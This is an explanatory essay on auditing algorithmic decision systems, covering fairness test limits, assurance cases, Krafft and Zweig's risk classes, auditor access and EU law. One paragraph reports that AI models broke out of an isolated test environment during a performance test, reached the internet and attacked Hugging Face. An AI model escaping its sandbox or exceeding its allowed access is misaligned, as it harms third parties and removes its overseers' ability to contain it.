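The selection of cases matters as much as the test. An auditor measuring separation needs cases that represent the real applicants, or enough cases from each group, while an auditor looking for individual errors needs varied cases. Pairwise testing provides this variety with few cases by including every combination of values for any two properties at least once. For three properties with three values each, it needs 9 cases instead of 27.

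Almost every test in the table needs a limit, because real systems never satisfy a fairness measure exactly. For separation, the auditor calculates the difference between the groups and compares it with the largest difference they will accept. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig point out that in most cases neither law nor standards give an explicit figure. Someone must therefore choose the limit and be ready to defend it. Separation needs two limits, one for the qualified and one for the unqualified, and more groups or protected attributes require more limits. A metamorphic test may need one limit on how far scores can deviate from the rule and another on how many applicants' scores can break it.

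Sample size restricts the choice of limit. Group β has only 20 qualified applicants, so each of them accounts for five percentage points. With a limit of three points, one different decision would make the system fail. The auditor should set the limit and the number of cases together before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the system meets.

### What ExamAI added

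These questions were part of ExamAI, a research project that ran from March 2020 to November 2021. According to the German Informatics Society's *ExamAI* page, the society coordinated the work of Saarland University, the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, the Fraunhofer institute IESE and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. A policy unit of Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs funded the project. The team studied eleven use cases from factories and human resources departments, including robots that work alongside people, background checks on applicants and automated assessments of CVs.

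Bernhard Waltl and Nikolas Becker, who wrote the project's audit framework, distinguish five levels in *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt* (roughly, "AI audits in the world of work"): the deployment scenario and use case, the life cycle of the software, the ADM system, its decision structures, and its decisions. For the applicant score, an auditor might first ask whether the employer should score people for this job at all, then examine how the developers update the program and how the cut-off works, and finally check the weights and individual scores. The tests in the table mainly produce evidence about the decisions, so a system could pass them all and still be unsuitable for its use case.

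Krafft had a smaller part in the published results. He is first author on two of the eight English publications that the German Informatics Society lists from the project, *Why Do We Need to Be Bots?* and a 2020 article with Zweig and Pascal König on which rules suit which ADM systems. He did not co-author the audit framework or the project's main proposal for documenting fairness, which Hauer, Adler and Zweig presented in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021).

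### Writing down why a system counts as fair

Hauer, Adler and Zweig combine two techniques from engineering. The first is to agree on acceptance tests before development begins. For the applicant score, the employer, the developers and other stakeholders might agree that acceptance rates for qualified men and women can differ by at most five percentage points. The developers then keep working on the score until it passes.

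The second technique, the assurance case, comes from safety engineering. It is a structured argument that a system has a required property, with evidence for each step. Kläs and colleagues, also in ExamAI, used assurance cases for safety-critical AI components. For the applicant score, the claim might be that the program treats men and women fairly enough to preselect candidates. The argument could have these parts:

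- Separation is the right measure, because the employer has a trustworthy record of who did the job well. The evidence is a review of how supervisors rated past employees.
- Five points is an acceptable limit. The evidence is the minutes of the meeting at which the employer and the works council agreed on it, including any objections.
- The score stays within the limit. The evidence is a test report that states how many people of each sex the testers included.
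- The result will remain valid. The evidence is a log showing that the test runs again whenever the developers change the program.

Such a document gives an auditor something specific to challenge. Someone who distrusts the supervisors' ratings can question the first step without disputing the statistics. The document also records the developers' decisions, which complements the auditor's notes on his or her own decisions. Setting the tests in advance also makes it harder for the team to switch to a more flattering measure later.

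The method also has weaknesses. The employer usually writes the argument and decides whom to invite, and rejected applicants are unlikely to take part. The participants may never agree on a measure, in which case the employer will probably choose one. A well-structured argument can also rest on a false premise. If supervisors rated women too harshly, some capable women will not count as qualified, and the score can pass the test even if the employer rejects those women because of it.

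Five years on, the debate about AI audits has moved beyond hiring software. In Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), Aleksandra Sowa calls for robust testing methods after an incident in summer 2026. During a performance test, OpenAI models found unknown vulnerabilities in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sowa argues that the models did what their makers had built them to do, and her suggested examiner's verdict is that they exceeded expectations. She adds that companies have so far been able to sell AI models without being able to explain how they work. The performance test gave evidence that the models could find vulnerabilities, but an assurance case would have needed separate evidence that they would stay inside the test environment.

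## How much access should auditors have, and who should audit?

Auditors need data to check an operator's assurance case, but the operator can often refuse to provide any. Krafft and Zweig (2019) propose a way to change this in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (roughly, "transparency and traceability of algorithmic decisions"), published in January 2019 by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. They argue that the more dangerous a system is, the more its operator should have to reveal.

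They distinguish transparency from traceability. An employer is transparent if it says which records it used to train its applicant score. The score becomes traceable only when an inspector gets those records and can check the claim.

### Why the same program can be harmless or dangerous

Krafft and Zweig place each system in a risk matrix with two axes. One axis is the harm that wrong decisions can do to individuals and to society. Harm to society can be much larger than the sum of the individual harms. A false story in a news feed wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, but spreading many such stories can destroy trust in a government.

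The other axis is how easily people can get a second evaluation. A shopper who dislikes one site's recommendations can try another site. Some German states check income tax returns automatically. Taxpayers there can't go to a competitor, but they can object and have an official review the case.

Both axes describe more than the program itself. In a passenger survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for their seats sat apart from their travel group, against an average of 18% across airlines. A Royal Aeronautical Society study of evacuations later showed that this is a safety risk as well as an annoyance, because separated families move towards each other, sometimes against the escape route, and slow everyone down. Testing the seating program would have shown where people sit, but not how they behave in an evacuation. Krafft and Zweig conclude that someone should monitor seat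 allocation permanently.

The example also shows how hard it is to rate a system in advance. Aviation experts supplied the decisive knowledge when the airlines were already separating families. A panel of computer scientists and consumer advocates might well have called the program harmless.

The harm a system can do also depends on who uses it. An adult can stop YouTube's automatic next video, but a toddler whose parents have left the room can't, so the same program with the same data can do far more harm to the toddler. Since nobody can approve such a system without knowing where it will operate, Krafft and Zweig reject an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body that would approve algorithms much as Germany's TÜV organisations approve cars.

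### Five classes of duties

The matrix leads to five classes. The duties add up, so an operator in class 3 also has to meet those of classes 1 and 2.

| Class | Example | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing advertisements | Nothing unless someone suspects harm |
| 1 | Search engine with little personalisation | The quality measure and result, the learning method, the system's role in the decision, and an interface for black-box tests |
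| 2 | Personalised job advertisements | The kinds of data used and their sources, and outputs from which overseers can recalculate the quality figures |
| 3 | Choosing who sees which election advertisement | The training data, a way to check the learning process, and decisions that people can trace |
| 4 | A citizen score such as China was planning | No learning system, unless its benefit provably outweighs the risk |

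Class 0 still allows an investigation after the fact. If a shop seemed to advertise more expensive clothes to one group, an examiner could compare the average prices and test whether the difference was due to chance. A confirmed problem could move the system up a class.

Class 1 systems need constant monitoring from outside. As a rule of thumb, Krafft and Zweig put a system in this class or higher if it takes part in a social decision process subject to legal requirements. They compare Google's practice with their list of requirements. Google published more than 150 pages on how its human raters judge search results, which was more than required, but it kept the ratings secret and said hardly anything about its learning method.

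In class 2, overseers check whether the system pursues the goal its operator claims. They can use the list of data to look for protected attributes and for stand-ins such as a history of buying beard care products. The job site Stepstone disclosed neither its data nor its quality measure.

In Class 3, inspectors get the training data and either the settings needed to repeat the training or a certified copy of the code. The copy has to be usable. In 2017 the French state published its tax software, with over 17,000 variables, in its own programming language but without the compiler needed to run it, so participants in a hackathon had to write one.

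Class 3 also limits operators to learning methods whose decisions people can follow, such as logistic regression or a single decision tree. This is the strictest of the duties because in 2019 it ruled out neural networks. Krafft and Zweig note that researchers were trying to make these networks explainable after training.

### Does this burden innovation?

Krafft and Zweig accept that high compliance costs would discourage new products, so they would apply each duty to as few systems as possible. Operators can also lower a system's class by disclosing more about it, because overseers who lack information have to assume the worst. Google's search engine is in class 1 only because outsiders can measure how much it personalises results, which they can hardly do for Facebook's news feed, so the news feed is in class 2.

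Graded duties are a better answer to the cost objection than the same rules for everyone, but Krafft and Zweig don't estimate what any class would cost. Sorting systems into classes also takes work. They propose workshops where companies, consumer advocates, politicians and lawyers place examples in the matrix together, and they admit that the result depends on who takes part. The Chinese government, for example, would presumably rate its citizen score as far less harmful than they do.

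A start-up can't budget for its duties until it knows its class, and the class may change for reasons outside its control. For example, some car insurers monitor how customers drive and set premiums accordingly. Krafft and Zweig consider this tolerable with regular checks for discrimination, because drivers can still buy ordinary insurance. They say that even a ban might become necessary if that option disappeared.

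### What the 2020 article changed

Krafft, Zweig and König rebuilt the matrix on agency theory in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, which appeared online in *Regulation & Governance* in October 2020. Economists and political scientists use agency theory to study what goes wrong when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent. The article treats the person a system assesses as the principal, even if she never chose the system. The agent is the system together with the people who commission, design and run it.

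Agency loss is the difference between how the agent behaves and how the principal can legitimately expect it to behave. For example, a job applicant can expect the program not to reject her because of her sex, though she can't expect to get the job. Every decision-maker makes some mistakes, so a wrong decision is an agency loss only if it causes avoidable harm.

The scope for agency loss replaces the chance of a second evaluation as the second axis. It depends on four things:

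- whether people can switch to another system
- whether they can judge the results for themselves
- whether the system is complex enough to learn something nobody foresaw
- whether it decides without a human check

The old axis covered the first of the four factors and part of the last. The new axis better explains why a medical program may need strict rules even where patients can choose between hospitals, because few patients can tell whether a diagnosis is right. It is also harder to apply, because an official can count competitors and routes of appeal, but the article gives no weights for combining the four factors.

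Krafft and colleagues also match classes 0 to 3 with four kinds of accountability. Market accountability is enough for a company that sends customers clothes they can return. Outcome accountability suits a search engine that might favour its own products in advertisements. Such a bias is tiny in each search and visible only across many. They want objective-based accountability for recruitment software, which means proof that the system pursues acceptable goals. They point out that nobody can inspect a human recruiter's motives in this way. Process accountability covers the data, the training and the individual decisions, and is meant for uses such as detecting breast cancer.

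The article is more cautious than the vzbv report in two places. It says only that interpretable models "may" be necessary in class 3. The report had put the selection of election advertisements in class 3, but the article mentions political microtargeting under class 4, as a practice that some people want to ban.

### Who runs the test cases?

Companies may resist providing even the class 1 interface. They often argue that disclosing how their systems work would damage their competitiveness or security, as Arora and Calegari report in their paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. One compromise is to use a mediator. For example, the auditor writes a thousand test applications, the employer's staff run them through the scoring system, and the auditor gets the results.

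Krafft, Hauer and Zweig see advantages for the operator in having its own staff run the tests. It doesn't have to build a secure interface and may feel that its business secrets are safer. But the auditor can hardly check whether the staff ran the tests properly or returned the true results. Krafft and his co-authors therefore find a test more credible when an independent party both designs and runs it.

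An auditor who has to accept a mediator could include test cases that copy real applications whose scores the auditor already knows from the applicants, and could submit other cases twice under different names. The employer would then risk exposure if it invented results. The employer could still run the tests on a cleaned-up version of the program, so these precautions work best if the auditor also collects real decisions after the test.

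This last problem remains with an interface, because an operator can recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. But an interface lets the auditor return unannounced, change the questions and repeat the test after an update. Where a rigged result would do serious harm, those advantages outweigh the cost of building the interface. The interface needn't expose the code, so trade secrecy is a weak argument against it.

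### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that audits can be more effective the more access auditors get, and that operators can feasibly provide this access and gain credibility by doing so. They distinguish black-box access, where auditors send queries and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can examine and even retrain the model, with grey-box access in between. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents such as the developers' methods and internal evaluations.

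Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum. An auditor who has chosen the inputs can attribute the outputs to the system, which is harder with indirect evidence such as a description of the training data. The auditor can run the same test before anyone uses the system on real people and again after the developers replace the model. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, but agree that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

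The two positions mostly concern different questions, so they are closer than the titles suggest. An auditor may need only queries to find out whether an applicant score treats men and women differently, but needs the training data and meeting minutes to find out why, and whether the employer knew. Krafft and Zweig's classes fit this well, except that they tie access to the danger of a system and not to the auditor's question. A complaint about a class 1 system may depend on what the developers knew, while one about a class 3 system may require only a comparison of two acceptance rates.

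Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which makes it possible to calculate how much evidence the audit needs. Someone first has to decide whether to presume that the system complies. Suppose a score accepts 80 of 100 qualified men and 72 of 100 qualified women, and the largest allowed difference is five percentage points. The observed difference is eight points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20. The auditor can't prove that the true difference exceeds five points, nor can the employer prove that it doesn't, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. A law that requires audits without assigning that burden leaves the outcome of such cases undecided.

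### What poor data do to an audit

Formal access helps auditors little if the data they receive are bad. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured the effect of bad data by simulating audits of two programs they had trained. One predicted reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the other predicted which of 221,702 people in New York had public health insurance. They first compared racial groups using a good set of audit data, then made the data worse and checked whether the auditor would still reach the same conclusion.

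Small samples caused serious errors. Cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates within the original confidence interval from 100% to 68%. In one case the parole program disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points. With 1,000 people in the sample, more than one audit in ten found a disadvantage for white people, and with 500 people, one in four did. Leaving a single important property out of the data could also mislead the auditor, while leaving out unimportant ones made little difference.

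Simple tables did surprisingly well, even with random noise added to protect individuals, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. In this scenario the auditor received only the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The noise changed each count by 1/ε people on average, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5 the average change is two people, which hardly matters even in a sample of 1,000. At ε = 0.05 it is twenty, and the auditor needs more than 5,000 people for a reliable result.

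In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts like these to examine the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits, and its analysis supported a legal finding of indirect discrimination.

For Krafft and Zweig's class 2, this means that overseers might be able to recalculate a quality or fairness figure without individual records from the operator. But tables contain only what the operator counted, and the auditor has to trust the counts. Zaccour and colleagues also deliberately chose one of the simplest audit tasks, comparing groups' results from a program with two possible outputs, so harder questions will probably need better data.

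### Who pays the auditor?

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors whom the organisation hires, and third parties it doesn't hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A hired auditor's contract may limit the scope of the audit, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. Third parties lack this incentive, but usually get less access. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a company can also hand over data too poor to reveal its system's unequal treatment, and still claim to be cooperative.

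Krafft and Zweig favour a public agency that would mainly enforce the disclosure duties and carry out some of the checks, with help from consumer organisations and specialised NGOs. A federation of consumer organisations, which has its own interest in the matter, published that recommendation. Krafft's position isn't purely academic either, because he has ties to the company Trusted AI GmbH. Such ties should be disclosed, but their existence isn't evidence that they influenced his proposals.

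Other industries audit their auditors. Cen and Alur mention the public bodies that oversee financial auditors in the US and the UK. It would also help if a regulator chose the auditor and the operator only paid the bill.

### Krafft's demands and European law

Krafft's thesis, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, calls for stronger rights for the people whose data a system processes, suitable interfaces for investigators, legal certainty for black-box analyses, and watchdogs that monitor systems continuously. Legal certainty matters because companies can threaten investigators as well as refuse them data. AlgorithmWatch, which had worked with Krafft's lab on the election study, ended its investigation of Instagram's algorithm because of corporate pressure.

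The vzbv report and the 2020 article predate the two EU laws that now cover many of the same issues, so any comparison with those laws is an outside interpretation, not Krafft's own.

The AI Act of 2024 also grades duties by risk. It bans some practices, including certain forms of social scoring, which corresponds to class 4. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain other AI systems, and leaves most systems alone. But the Act relies mainly on a list of uses, which includes targeted job advertisements, credit scoring and systems meant to influence elections, but not airline seating or car insurance. A start-up can learn its duties sooner from a list than from a workshop, but a list misses harm that comes from an unexpected setting. The Act also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, although Krafft's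 definition of an ADM system includes them.

High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after substantial changes. For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which is far from the independent testing that Krafft and Zweig want. Only supervisory authorities get access close to class 3. They can demand the training data, if necessary through an interface, and even the source code if other tests have proved insufficient.

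Under the Act, duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the current text for the date that applies. The German government's implementing bill gives the central supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. This resembles the single agency that Krafft and Zweig supported.

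The Digital Services Act comes closer to the outside access Krafft demands in his thesis. Researchers approved by a national authority can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A team repeating the election study could apply for Google's data instead of relying on a plug-in, and could also request data on Facebook's news feed. The data may be less detailed, because platforms should anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless that would make the research impossible.

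The platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that the same auditor may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, which is still long enough to become dependent on a client.

None of this access extends to the programs that employers use to score applicants or that welfare offices use to detect fraud. A charity that suspects such a program of discrimination can complain to the authority under the AI Act, and a rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation. Neither Act gives the charity a right to an interface for running its own tests.
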